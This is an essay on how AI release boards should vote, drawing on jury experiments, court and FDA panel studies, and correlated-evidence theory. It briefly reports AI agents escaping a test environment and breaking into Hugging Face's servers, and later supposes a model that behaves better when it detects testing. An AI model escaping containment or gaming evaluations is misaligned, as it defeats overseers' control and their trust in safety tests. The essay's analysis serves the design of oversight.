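Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations on releases. They maintain that they acted within their jobs and the company's norms at the time. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and he wrote that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email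 for recruiting. She said that she had asked the company to end that access, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

OpenAI rejected their account, saying that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Balesni said he believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The public statements do not settle which side is right, and OpenAI has not described the alleged violations in detail.

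The case also differs from a vote on a release, because the dispute is about sharing information with outsiders and the three do not say in the letter that they sat on a release board. It is relevant because they claim that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, since nobody knew any longer which conduct could get them dismissed. They offer no survey or other measurement of this fear. If they are right, uncertainty about the rules could discourage a reviewer from reporting a warning even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals. Korbak and colleagues asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would reduce that uncertainty whoever is right about the dismissals.

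## Do people vote as if their own vote decides?

The strategic view assumes that reviewers reason in a difficult way, drawing conclusions from a split among their colleagues that they can only imagine. If reviewers do not reason this way, a higher threshold gives them no strategic reason to approve more readily, and simple arithmetic that treats their voting habits as fixed predicts the board's decisions better.

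Votes alone rarely show how someone reasoned. A reviewer who approves despite a warning may have thought about being pivotal, but she may also fear danger less than her colleagues, or have heard something in a meeting that outweighed the warning. Experimenters can rule out the other explanations by fixing everyone's payoffs and controlling what each person knows. Researchers who study judges and drug experts have to rely on statistics, and their conclusions are less certain.

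### Student juries

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* reports the first experiment to test strategic voting under unanimity. Caltech students voted in groups of three or six on which of two states was true, one representing guilt and the other innocence. The states were initially equally likely, and each student had a private signal that was right 70% of the time. Each student earned 50 cents if the group decided correctly and five cents if it made either mistake. These payoffs correspond to a caution level of 0.5 on a release board, and an innocent signal corresponds to a warning.

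Groups that voted without a straw poll give a cleaner test of pivotal reasoning than groups that took one first. The method used earlier to find the five-person board's equilibrium also gives a prediction for these groups. When conviction needs every vote, it predicts that students with an innocent signal will vote to convict 31% of the time in a group of three and 65% of the time in a group of six. The actual rates were 36% and 48%.

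Ali, Goeree and colleagues (2008) compared these results with new experiments at UCLA to find out whether it matters that a committee stays together. The Caltech groups were ad hoc: the experimenters reshuffled the students after every vote. In the standing committees at UCLA, the same people voted together 30 times. Their signals were right 67% of the time, rather than the 70% assumed in the first two rows of the table, but this changes the predictions by only a few percentage points.

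| Groups voting under unanimity | Votes to convict on an innocent signal (3 / 6 members) | Innocent defendants convicted (3 / 6) | Guilty defendants convicted (3 / 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If everyone followed her signal | 0% / 0% | 2.7% / 0.1% | 34% / 12% |
| Equilibrium prediction | 31% / 65% | 14% / 19% | 50% / 52% |
| Ad hoc groups | 36% / 48% | 19% / 3% | 47% / 27% |
| Standing groups | 35% / 52% | 6% / 1% | 39% / 27% |

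Members of standing and ad hoc committees voted almost identically. A release board is a standing committee, so this removes one reason for dismissing the laboratory evidence. Ali and colleagues did not test whether the small differences were statistically significant, because successive decisions by the same group are not independent. The similarity may disappear when members have to pay for their information. *Standing versus Ad Hoc Committees with Costly Information Acquisition* (Seebauer and Großer, 2017) reports an experiment of that kind, in which both types of committee performed poorly and standing committees did worse.

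The groups' verdicts fit the theory much less well than the individual votes. In a group of three, the theory predicts fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity (14%) than under a two-vote majority (22%). In a group of six, it predicts Feddersen and Pesendorfer's reversal, with 19% under unanimity and 7% if four votes are enough. The reversal did not happen. Ad hoc groups of six convicted one innocent defendant in 34 trials, where the theory predicts about six. The standing groups convicted one in 97, against a predicted 20. Across the Caltech experiment, Guarnaschelli and colleagues found fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule.

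The verdicts differ so much from the prediction because requiring unanimity magnifies small differences in how individuals vote. If students with an innocent signal vote to convict 48% of the time instead of 65%, each member of the group votes to convict an innocent defendant about 64% of the time instead of 75%. The chance that all six do so, as a conviction requires, falls from 19% to 7%. Students with a guilty signal also voted to acquit about 10% of the time, which they have no reason to do under the theory. One such vote prevents a conviction, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent.

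Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both the votes and the verdicts with a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which people usually choose the better option but make more mistakes when a mistake would hurt them less. With mistakes allowed, the theory describes individual votes well but no longer makes its most alarming prediction, at least for groups of this size.

Reviewers on a five-person release board with a caution level of 0.5 might vote roughly as the students did, approving 45% of the time on a warning and 92% of the time on a clear signal. If they did, the board would release 7% of dangerous models and 29% of safe ones under unanimity. That rate of dangerous releases is 30 times what unanimity would produce if every reviewer followed her signal, so a defender of high thresholds who ignored strategic voting would greatly overestimate the protection unanimity gives.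 But it is still less than half the 16.3% under majority rule when everyone follows her signal.

The students knew exactly how accurate their signals were, but no reviewer knows this about a safety test. In *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, Li and Suzuki (2015) again compared majority rule with unanimity, but didn't tell participants how accurate their signals were. Their results suggest that people can still vote strategically, as they did in the earlier experiments.

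### Imagining a vote and seeing one

Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, point out that voting against one's signal does not prove that a person is reasoning as if their own vote decides. They accept that the Caltech students went against their signals under unanimity but not under majority rule, as the theory predicts. However, almost any vote is rational for someone with suitable beliefs about how the others will vote. Some people may also vote to convict under unanimity simply to avoid making the final decision themselves, because a single vote to acquit frees the defendant. Similarly, a reviewer on a release board might approve a launch despite a warning to avoid being the only person holding it up.

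The increase from 36% in groups of three to 48% in groups of six is some evidence against this explanation, since a fixed reluctance to decide would not depend on group size. But people might dread being the lone holdout more when the group is larger.

Esponda and Vespa designed a task in which the right vote depends almost entirely on reasoning about when one's own vote decides the outcome. Each participant votes alongside two computers. One ball is selected from a jar of ten, for example seven red and three blue, and the participant votes on its colour without seeing it. The computers' votes depend on the ball's colour, under rules that the participant knows. If the ball is red, both computers vote red. If it is blue, each computer votes blue with a given probability, such as 90%, and otherwise votes red. The participant earns $2 if the majority votes for the right colour.

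The participant should vote blue, although voting red looks sensible because most of the balls are red. If the selected ball is red, both computers vote red and she wins whatever she does. Her vote matters only if the computers disagree, which can happen only if the ball is blue. This reasoning holds however many red balls there are, and it doesn't require her to guess what other people will do or calculate any probabilities. In this example, voting blue wins 99.7% of the time and voting red wins 94.3%, so voting red costs her about 11 cents a round.

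Participants played 45 rounds in which the jar and the computers' rules varied. Only about 10% voted correctly throughout. By round 40, 19% of the 60 people who received no feedback had become consistently correct, compared with 47% of the 58 who learned the result after each round. The experimenters then asked questions meant as hints, such as whether a participant's vote could change the majority's choice if the ball was red, but these had no significant effect.

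A written explanation of the right answer helped more, raising the share of correct voters to 57% without feedback and 62% with it. But some of this understanding was shallow. In the first round after the explanation, which was identical to the worked example, 75% voted correctly, but many of them went wrong once the experimenters swapped the colours. The published version, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014), reports that 50% to 80% of people behaved non-optimally, depending on feedback.

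Another 58 people did the same task but saw the computers' votes before casting their own. When the computers had split, 78% worked out that the ball must be blue. This took the same inference as before, but they no longer had to imagine the split. The experimenters then asked the people who had worked it out to advise someone who would vote without seeing the computers' votes, and 79% gave the wrong advice.

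The best available evidence on what goes wrong is that most of these people could learn from votes they had seen, but few could learn from votes they had to imagine. People have similar difficulty outside voting. In *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2023) asked people how they would revise a belief if they received a piece of information, and compared the answers with how people revise it once they have the information. They found that people treat information as less informative when it is hypothetical.

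Ward's *Essays in Experimental Economics* reports somewhat better reasoning. In several variations of the jury game, a large share of participants voted as if they had thought about being pivotal. Participants largely failed to do this in another variation, perhaps because the other voters' strategies were counterintuitive. Many people may have a rough sense that if everybody else favours something, they could be the one who is mistaken. This would help them in an ordinary jury game but not with Esponda and Vespa's computer voters.

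#### Voting in turn

If people reason better about votes they can see, they should vote more as the theory predicts when they vote one at a time. Fully strategic voters need not vote any differently. Ali and colleagues credit Dekel and Piccione with showing that the equilibrium of a simultaneous vote is also an equilibrium when members vote in order. A strategic juror already votes as though everyone else had voted to convict, so she learns nothing new from watching them do it.

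Ali and colleagues also ran sessions in which students voted openly, one after another. In ad hoc groups of six, students who had an innocent signal and had seen only votes to convict voted to convict 62% of the time. This is much closer to the predicted 66% than the 48% in the simultaneous vote. In standing groups of six, the rate was 50%, about the same as in the simultaneous vote. When voting in turn, both kinds of group convicted 13% of innocent defendants, up from 3% or less, and between 33% and 38% of guilty ones, up from 27%.

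*Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries and a higher threshold of reasonable doubt than earlier experiments, offers a reason why the order of voting might matter. A juror who sees several votes that contradict her own evidence becomes more aware that her vote could decide the verdict. She might also copy the others. Ali and colleagues saw signs of copying, since later voters with innocent signals often followed earlier votes to convict.

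### Supreme Court justices

Students voting for a dollar are very different from experts deciding whether to release an AI model. U.S. Supreme Court justices are closer in some respects, because they are experienced professionals who vote together for years on questions they take seriously. *The Value of Information in the Court* (Iaryczower and Shum, 2012) analysed cases from 1953 to 2008 in which all nine justices voted. In its model, each justice has an accuracy and a threshold, much like a reviewer's accuracy and caution level. The threshold is how probable it must be that the law favours the plaintiff (here, the party bringing the appeal) before the justice will rule for that party.

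A justice's leaning and the accuracy of their information affect the voting record differently. Because all nine justices hear the same case, those with accurate information tend to vote together. A justice with a strong leaning votes the same way in case after case. One whose votes vary and who is often in the minority probably has less accurate information. Using these patterns, Iaryczower and Shum estimated that what justices learned about a case changed their initial leaning about 44% of the time.

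Votes alone cannot show whether a justice considers that his own vote might decide the case. Justice Anthony Kennedy's votes in one class of basic-rights cases between 1994 and 2004 imply that, if he considered only his own reading of each case, he needed to be about 52% sure before ruling for the plaintiff. If he voted as though his colleagues had split four against four, they imply a threshold of about 18%. The second threshold is lower because the model estimates that such a split is five times as likely when the law favours the defendant. A justice who took this into account would vote for the plaintiff as often as Kennedy did only if he were much more sympathetic to plaintiffs than one who did not. Both explanations fit the record equally well. Someone studying a release board's votes would have the same difficulty unless they had separate evidence of how cautious each reviewer was.

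Iaryczower and Shum tested indirectly whether justices consider only their own evidence or vote strategically. A justice who considers only her own evidence should vote the same way whoever else is on the court, whereas a strategic justice needs to know how her colleagues vote in order to interpret a split. Iaryczower and Shum checked whether a justice's votes varied with the average ideology and qualifications of the other eight. They did in basic-rights and criminal cases, the two largest groups, but not in economic or federalism cases. The researchers call this test informal. The pattern is only weak evidence of pivotal reasoning, because colleagues can also influence a justice by arguing with her, and a court with different members may choose different cases to hear.

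They also considered whether the justices pool everything they know before voting. If justices did this and their leanings did not differ too much, most decisions would be unanimous, but between 56% and 72% were not, depending on the type of case. A second check allows for larger differences in leanings. Suppose two justices have the same information, and one votes for the plaintiff while the other votes for the defendant. The first must lean more towards plaintiffs, so the two should never vote the other way round in a similar case. Among 41 similar basic-rights cases, the researchers found such reversals for 68 of the 72 ordered pairs of justices. This is good evidence against complete sharing, although cases that look alike in a database can differ in ways that matter to the justices.

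The effect of a unanimity rule on the court depends on whether justices vote strategically, which is unresolved. Iaryczower and Shum simulated a court that needed all nine votes to rule against a defendant. If justices consider only their own evidence, this rule almost eliminates wrongful rulings against defendants but produces a great many in their favour. If justices vote strategically, wrongful rulings against defendants become more common than under majority rule. Total errors rise in both cases, so the data support the claim that unanimity would make the court less accurate overall. But unless one already assumes that justices are strategic, the data don't support Feddersen and Pesendorfer's reversal, in which unanimity leads to more wrongful rulings against defendants.

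The estimates are also open to challenge. According to *The Value of Information in the Court*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, Hansen and colleagues reproduced the calculations in a 2015 reanalysis, but the catalogue records challenges to the robustness of the results.

### Drug advisory panels

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration's advisory panels work more like a release board. Outside experts read briefing material from the company and the agency, discuss it, usually for a whole day, and vote on whether a drug or device is safe and effective. But their votes are advisory, and no fixed number of them decides the outcome, so no panel member is pivotal in the exact sense the theory requires. The panels are mainly useful for studying whether experts learn from one another's votes.

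Until August 2007, panel members announced and explained their votes one at a time. Since then, they have voted simultaneously by pressing buttons and have given their reasons afterwards. The agency made the change because it worried that later voters were following earlier ones.

The change helps researchers tell whether members follow each other or merely agree. Experts who have read the same trial data will often vote alike even if they ignore each other. When they vote simultaneously, only such common influences can make their votes agree. If votes cast in turn agree more than simultaneous votes do, and later votes depend on earlier ones, some members are probably following others. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, built a model around this comparison and fitted it to more than 10,000 votes. In their model, as in the release-board model, members share a common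 prior and receive private signals of a certain accuracy, so the estimates separate what members knew in common from what they learned from each other's votes.

Newham and Midjord estimate that about half of the panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes went the other way. Panelists did so in only 9% of votes cast in turn, presumably because earlier votes often agreed with their own view or were too evenly divided to outweigh it. Temporary members were more likely to follow earlier votes than regular members were. Newham and Midjord conclude that simultaneous voting makes better use of what the panel knows.

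*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 panel meetings between 1999 and 2016, offers evidence against the idea that members following one another explains most of the change. After 2007, the share of questions that ended in a unanimous vote fell from about 45% to 26%. Members also asked one another more questions, shared speaking time more equally and covered a wider range of topics. The researchers measured the range of topics with software that represents words as points in space, with similar meanings close together, and calculated how widely each meeting's words were spread. Once they accounted for this range, the direct effect of the voting method on unanimity shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

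Their explanation is that someone who expects to hear other people's votes before casting her own can be passive in the discussion, but if she has to vote without hearing them, she has a reason to ask questions first. If so, some of the agreement before 2007 came from narrow discussions, and Newham and Midjord's 9% could be too high.

The study also found that panels made fewer serious mistakes after the change. Although they recommended a slightly larger share of drugs, a smaller proportion of those drugs later left the market for safety or efficacy reasons or received a boxed warning, the agency's prominent label for serious risks. However, every panel changed its procedure at the same time, so there is no comparison group, and anything else that changed around 2007 could have contributed. The topics discussed in a meeting also depend on the drug, so a difficult drug may produce both a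 broad discussion and a divided vote without one causing the other.

Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, used a different model of these panels, based on meeting transcripts, and also found that deliberation significantly improved the accuracy of decisions. Talking seems to have helped the panels, as it did Goeree and Yariv's laboratory groups. None of this shows that panel members imagine a close vote and reason backwards from it, because the evidence is about votes and arguments they had actually heard.

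### Small boards of experts

Having reviewers vote in turn may produce the effects of strategic voting even if none of them thinks strategically. Suppose a five-person board has a caution level of 0.9, requires unanimity and asks its reviewers to announce their votes one after another. If the first four approve, a fifth reviewer with a warning will also approve, provided she believes that they followed their signals. This takes no more reasoning than most of Esponda and Vespa's participants managed when they could see the computers' votes. A fourth reviewer with a warning would still reject. The board therefore has four vetoes instead of five, as in the earlier case where one reviewer always approved, and its rate of dangerous releases rises from 0.24% to 0.81%. A developer that wants five independent judgements should have its reviewers vote simultaneously.

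When reviewers vote without talking, a cautious board can block too many models if its members don't consider when their own votes would be pivotal. Even under the four-vote rule, reviewers with a caution level of 0.9 reject every model if they consider only their own evidence. Esponda and Vespa found that about half of people who had received feedback reasoned strategically. If each reviewer had an even chance of doing so, only 19% of five-person boards would have the at least four strategic reviewers needed to release anything. The rest would block every model unless their members shared their evidence first.

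Experience might help, but Ali and colleagues' results from standing committees suggest that meeting repeatedly is not enough. Esponda and Vespa's participants improved when they saw the result of every round, but a release board seldom gets feedback that good. Even a board that voted every month would need almost four years to hold 45 votes.

Release boards are small, which probably makes their reviewers vote more as the theory predicts. In the student juries, groups of three voted against an innocent signal at a rate within about five percentage points of the prediction, but groups of six did so much less often than predicted. Explaining the pivotal argument to reviewers in writing would probably bring them closer still to the theory. That isn't always desirable, because strategic voting under unanimity serves the public badly when reviewers are less cautious than the public.

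The student experiments are least informative about very cautious voters. The Caltech and UCLA students lost the same amount from either error, whereas a release board fears one error far more than the other. For a five-person board with a caution level of 0.9, the theory predicts that warned reviewers will approve less than 5% of the time under unanimity. A larger penalty for wrongful convictions would presumably have made the students more careful if they were reasoning, even roughly, about being pivotal, but it might not have if they were avoiding being the lone holdout. If this board's reviewers voted as the students did and approved 45% of the time when warned, its average loss would be 0.068, compared with 0.043 in equilibrium and 0.05 if it blocked every model.

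Large stakes could push reviewers either way, since a reviewer who might help cause a disaster has more reason to think carefully but also more reason to fear blame for her vote. The student experiments paid too little to show which effect is stronger. Judges and drug experts face serious consequences, but no researcher set how cautious they were or controlled what they knew. An experiment could settle the question for release boards by giving safety professionals realistic test reports, penalizing a dangerous release much more heavily than a blocked safe one, and varying only the number of approvals required.

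## What changes when reviewers share evidence, differ in skill or must work for their information

In the student juries and in the running example, each voter gets a separate, equally accurate signal without having to work for it. On a real release board, several reviewers may rely on the same report, one may understand it far better than the others, and a busy reviewer may only skim it.

### Reviewers who can all be misled together

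Suppose that half the time the five reviewers see separate signals, as before, and half the time they all see one common signal, perhaps because they all rely on the same laboratory's test. The common signal is also right 70% of the time, and the reviewers don't know which situation they are in. If the model is dangerous, a common signal has a 30% chance of being clear, and all five reviewers then approve. With signal voting, the four-vote rule releases a dangerous model with probability

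0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.031 = 0.165.

Under unanimity the result is 0.151. When all signals were independent, the two rates were 3.1% and 0.24%.

| Approvals required | Dangerous models released | Safe models released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 23.2% | 76.8% | 0.116 |
| 4 of 5 | 16.5% | 61.4% | 0.094 |
| 5 of 5 | 15.1% | 43.4% | 0.096 |

Requiring the fifth vote here cuts dangerous releases by less than a tenth, compared with a factor of 13 when signals were independent. No threshold can bring the release rate for dangerous models below 15%. Adding reviewers doesn't help much either, since a nine-member board that required six approvals would still release 16.3% of dangerous models. All three rules in the table have a higher average loss than blocking every model, which has an average loss of 0.05.

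The extra reviewers add little. By a standard statistical formula, if any two reviewers' signals have correlation r once the true state is fixed, the average of n signals has the same variance as the average of n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r] independent ones. In this example r is 0.5, so five reviewers are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and a board of any size is equivalent to fewer than two.

Secret ballots do not solve this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against assuming that votes are independent just because voters do not influence one another. People who never speak may still have read the same evidence or learned the same methods, and even a hot or noisy room can impair everyone's judgement. Since the prior already reflects what all the reviewers have read, they should vote on what they have found themselves. If all five base their votes on the common report,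 the board counts it five more times.

Condorcet's theorem can be revised to allow for shared evidence, but only by giving up the conclusion that a large group's majority is almost certain to be right. According to the encyclopedia, the theorem's two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. To make votes independent, a theorist has to hold fixed everything that affects several voters at once, including whether their shared evidence is misleading. But when that evidence is misleading, most voters will probably be wrong, which violates the assumption that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

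For example, suppose that safety tests work well on five models in six, and each reviewer is right about those models 80% of the time. On the sixth model the tests are misleading, and each reviewer is right only 20% of the time. Averaged over all models, a reviewer is right 70% of the time, a majority of three 76.4% and a majority of five 79.5%. No board of any size can do better than 83.3%, because a large board is nearly always wrong about the sixth model. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) prove a general theorem of this kind, in which large groups are fallible but still better than small ones.

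But larger groups are not always better. The encyclopedia's version of the theorem requires that, for any margin, voters' accuracy exceeds one half by that margin at least as often as it falls short by it. That condition fails if reviewers are right 80% of the time on three-quarters of models and 40% of the time on the rest. The majority's accuracy then peaks at about 80% with eleven reviewers and falls towards 75% as the board grows. Kaniovski (2008) finds that, with another kind of correlation, enlarging a jury can do harm up to a certain size and good beyond it. Dewan credits a 1992 paper by Krishna Ladha with the more basic point that correlated votes make groups worse at combining what their members know.

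In *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises*, a talk on the same work, Dietrich distinguishes designing a voting rule from designing the conditions in which people form their opinions. For a board with shared evidence, those conditions matter more than the rule. If the developer reduced the chance of a common signal from 50% to 10%, for instance by having reviewers commission different tests, the four-vote rule would release 5.8% of dangerous models instead of 16.5%.

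### When unanimous approval is a warning sign

If exactly four of the five reviewers approve in the half-shared example, they must have seen separate signals, and the model is safe with probability 0.927. If all five approve, they may all have seen the same misleading signal, and the probability falls to 0.742. A board with a caution level of 0.9 should therefore release the model after four approvals and block it after five. Five approvals become weaker evidence than four once the chance of a common signal exceeds only 4.2%, and they no longer justify release once it exceeds 6.8%.

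Strategic voting does not protect against this error. Under the four-vote rule, no single reviewer can stop a release that all five would approve, so nobody is pivotal when a common error leads them all to approve wrongly. A reviewer is pivotal only when her colleagues disagree, which can happen only if the signals were separate. Signal voting therefore remains an equilibrium, even though its average loss is nearly twice that of blocking every model.

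Reviewers can do better by asking one another where their evidence came from. Suppose they always found out when they had all relied on one signal. If they blocked the model in those cases and otherwise required four approvals, they would release 1.5% of dangerous models and 26% of safe ones, and the average loss would fall from 0.094 to 0.044. Coughlan's straw poll would not reveal that reviewers had relied on the same signal, because it counts only clear signals and warnings.

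Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, show that even a rare fault can have this effect. They used error rates from a police line-up experiment in which witnesses picked the culprit 52% of the time when he was there. The researchers estimated that witnesses would pick an innocent suspect 13% of the time. They then supposed that 1% of line-ups are so badly run that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased in this way, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

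In the running example, a fault in the tests might give every reviewer a clear signal whether or not the model is safe. This could happen to everyone who relied on test results if the model recognised when it was being tested and behaved better then. With a 1% chance of such a fault, five approvals multiply the odds of safety by 14 instead of 69. Ten approvals out of ten multiply them by only 3.8, because honest reviewers with separate signals would rarely all agree. If the chance of a fault is above 1.8%, five approvals no longer justify release.

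Running the same test again doesn't remove the fault. Gunn and colleagues give the example of a program that checks whether a number is prime. Each run has at most a one-in-four chance of wrongly accepting a number that isn't, so many runs should make a mistake almost impossible. But a memory error could make the program accept every number, and repeating the test on the same computer would never reveal it, so the overall chance of error can't fall below the chance of the memory error. These calculations assume that a faulty test carries no information. If it carries a little, confidence falls at first and then rises again once enough results come in.

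The Sanhedrin's rule, under which a unanimous vote to convict acquitted the defendant, was one response to suspicious agreement. Gunn and colleagues quote the Talmud's explanation that the court must wait until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. In Dewan's model of the rule, a free judge who wants a conviction will vote to acquit if he sees that everyone else has voted to convict, because his dissent makes the conviction valid.

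That reaction would make the rule useless for protecting a release board against errors its members share. If five honest reviewers had all read the same misleading report, one of them could cast a token rejection and the model would go ahead. The Talmud's delay is a better precedent. Before a unanimous approval took effect, a board could check whether its members had relied on the same tests.

Pressure from above does not always produce unanimity either. Dewan expects someone who wants to control a court to capture every judge only if a conviction could fail without all of them. After 2015, Poland's governing party packed the Constitutional Tribunal with enough loyal judges for a reliable majority, and the remaining judges went on dissenting. The same tactic could work on a release board that requires only four votes out of five. Dewan suggests that dissent is hard to fake when judges have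 to give reasons and the court records them. A developer could likewise require its reviewers to give reasons and keep a record of them.

### A specialist among generalists

Reviewers also differ in how much their opinions are worth. Suppose reviewer i's signal is right with probability pᵢ. A clear signal from her multiplies the odds of safety by pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), and a warning divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so that each reviewer has a weight of

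wᵢ = ln[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)].

The board should add the weights of everyone with a clear signal, subtract the weights of everyone with a warning, and release the model if the total is at least

ln[q/(1 − q)] + ln(prior odds of danger).

A reviewer who is right half the time has a weight of zero.

A board might have one biosecurity specialist, who is right 90% of the time, and four generalists, who are each right 60% of the time. The specialist's weight is ln 9, or 2.20, and each generalist's is ln 1.5, or 0.41. The four generalists together have a weight of 1.62, less than the specialist alone. If the specialist has a warning and all four generalists have clear signals, a four-vote rule would release the model even though the odds that it is safe are 1.5⁴ ÷ 9, or 0.56, which is a probability of 36%.

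With an even prior, six generalists would have to receive signals of safety for the model to be more likely safe than dangerous despite a specialist's warning, and eleven to meet a caution level of 0.9. Four would be enough only if the specialist is right less than 83.5% of the time and the board requires less evidence of safety than usual, for example because it considers the two errors equally bad.

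| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 4 of 5 | 4.1% | 44.1% | 0.046 |
| All 5 | 0.26% | 11.7% | 0.045 |
| Specialist and at least 3 generalists | 1.8% | 42.8% | 0.037 |
| Specialist and at least 2 generalists | 5.2% | 73.9% | 0.037 |

More than half of the dangerous releases under the four-vote rule happen over the specialist's objection. Giving her a veto prevents those releases and blocks hardly any more safe models. The last two rules have the same average loss because a clear signal from the specialist, with the generalists evenly split, gives odds of exactly 9. At those odds, a board with a caution level of 0.9 is indifferent between releasing and blocking the model.

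When votes are equal, weaker reviewers can sometimes help by ignoring their own evidence. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich describe a three-person committee with one expert who is always right. Under majority rule, her vote decides the outcome if one of the other two always votes yes and the other always votes no. They show more generally that signal voting is always an equilibrium under the best weighted rule, but when members differ in skill it may not be one even under the best equal-vote rule. On the specialist's board, unanimity is the best equal-vote rule, but the average loss would fall from 0.045 to 0.043 if one generalist approved every model.

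Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich also mention practical reasons for equal votes, such as having to fix the rule before choosing the members or wanting to keep votes confidential. A developer may also overestimate its specialist. If she were right only 70% of the time, a rule requiring her approval and that of three generalists would release 5.4% of dangerous models, compared with 7.2% under the ordinary four-vote rule. Her veto would still help, but both rules would do worse than blocking every model.

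Giving each reviewer a single weight may be too crude. Expertise in biological weapons is no reason to give a reviewer extra weight on cyberattacks, and some experts' warnings are much stronger evidence than their failure to find a flaw. Suppose a reviewer finds a serious flaw in 30% of dangerous models and wrongly reports one in 1% of safe models. Her warning divides the odds that a model is safe by 30, but a clear result multiplies them by only 1.4. A board can handle both problems by giving each specialist a veto in her own field, although this also shows anyone who wants to pressure the board which reviewer to target.

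The weights also apply only if the reviewers' signals are independent. If the four generalists have all read the same report and nothing else, together they should get the weight of one generalist, which further strengthens the case for listening to the specialist.

### When reviewers must work for their information

A reviewer who investigates a model bears the whole burden of the work, while everyone on the board benefits from a better decision. She benefits from investigating only if it might change that decision. On the five-person board with accuracy 0.7 and a caution level of 0.9, suppose that the other four investigate and follow their signals. Under the four-vote rule, investigating too would lower her expected loss by 0.0042, about half a percent of her loss from a dangerous release. On a board of 25 that required 14 approvals, the reduction would be about a tenth as large.

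Under unanimity, the fifth reviewer would gain nothing by investigating. Her colleagues' four clear signals would outweigh a warning from her whenever her vote was decisive, so she may as well approve without reading anything. If effort has a small cost, four reviewers investigate and one always approves. If the cost is between 0.0034 and 0.0050, only three investigate. At a cost of 0.004, the board would therefore use five signals under the four-vote rule but three under unanimity. Its average loss, excluding effort, would be 0.037 under the four-vote rule and 0.045 under unanimity.

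Persico (2004), in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, studies how to choose a committee's size and voting rule when members must work for their information. He proves that a rule close to unanimity can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough, whatever the members' preferences and however much effort the information takes to get. Koriyama and Szentes (2009), in *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, explain the intuition. Under unanimity, a member's vote seldom decides the outcome, but it does so more often when signals are accurate. For a safe model, the chance that four colleagues who vote according to their signals all approve is 13% if p is 0.6, 24% if it is 0.7 and 66% if it is 0.9.

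In this theory, unanimity is the best rule only if reviewers' signals are accurate, but accuracy alone is not enough to make it best. If all five reviewers in the running example were right 90% of the time, three approvals would be enough. Persico's result poses the biggest problem for a developer that wants unanimity because it is very cautious and its tests are poor. Extreme caution favours unanimity when information is free, but when reviewers have to work for their information, caution can't make up for inaccurate signals.

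#### Strict standards as a spur to effort

Li (2001), in *A Theory of Conservatism*, gives a reason to set a standard that would be too strict if the evidence were already available. Suppose reviewers start out 95% sure that a model is safe and have a caution level of 0.9. If nobody tests the model, they will release it, at an expected loss of 0.045 each. One reviewer could run a test with accuracy 0.7, and the board would block the model if the test gave a warning. This would reduce each reviewer's expected loss to 0.042. The tester would gain only 0.003, so she won't run the test if her effort counts as a loss of 0.01, although the five reviewers together would gain 0.015.

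Now suppose the board commits to blocking any model that nobody has tested. If the reviewer does no work, a model that is probably safe will be blocked, at an expected loss of 0.095. The test is now worth 0.053 to her, so she runs it. The rule works because the reviewers themselves would dislike what happens if nobody tests the model.

*Decision-making in Committees* (Li and Suen, 2009) makes clear that the rule must go against whatever the group would do by default. If reviewers expect to approve nearly every model, the standard for release should be stricter than the evidence alone would justify. But the reviewers in the running example, who start from even odds, would block an untested model by default. By the same logic, their developer should make release easier, so that the reviewers investigate for fear of releasing a dangerous model. No sensible developer would take that risk with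 a model that might kill thousands of people, since a dangerous model would go out if the reviewers didn't investigate. Li's argument therefore supports strict standards only where release is the normal outcome.

The threat also has to be credible. A board that has done no testing by the launch date will be tempted to release the model anyway, because its members still think it is probably safe. Koriyama and Szentes doubt that committees can usually bind themselves to such a threat, so they assume that a committee makes the best decision it can with the evidence it has.

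Persico's result concerns the number of votes needed, while Li's concerns how strong the combined evidence must be, so their advice about strictness only seems opposite. A board can demand strong evidence without giving every member a veto, for instance by requiring certain tests to be complete before it considers a model and then requiring four votes out of five.

#### How much an oversized board costs

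In Koriyama and Szentes' model, committee members have the same preferences and decide simultaneously whether to buy a signal at a fixed price. Up to a certain committee size, every member buys one. In larger committees, some members stop buying or buy only sometimes, and the result can be worse than in a smaller committee. The best size is therefore limited, but exceeding it does little harm. Even the worst equilibrium of an oversized committee does better than a committee two members smaller than the best size. In one example with a population of 100, the best committee has 12 members, and adding dozens more does only tiny harm.

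The theorem requires the value of each additional signal to fall fast enough. Koriyama and Szentes show that this condition fails when signals have only two values, as they do in the running example. The table shows what happens if the reviewers who investigate pool their signals and make the best decision.

| Reviewers who investigate | Average loss | Value of the last signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0500 | – |
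| 1 | 0.0500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0500 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0450 | 0.0050 |
| 4 | 0.0416 | 0.0034 |
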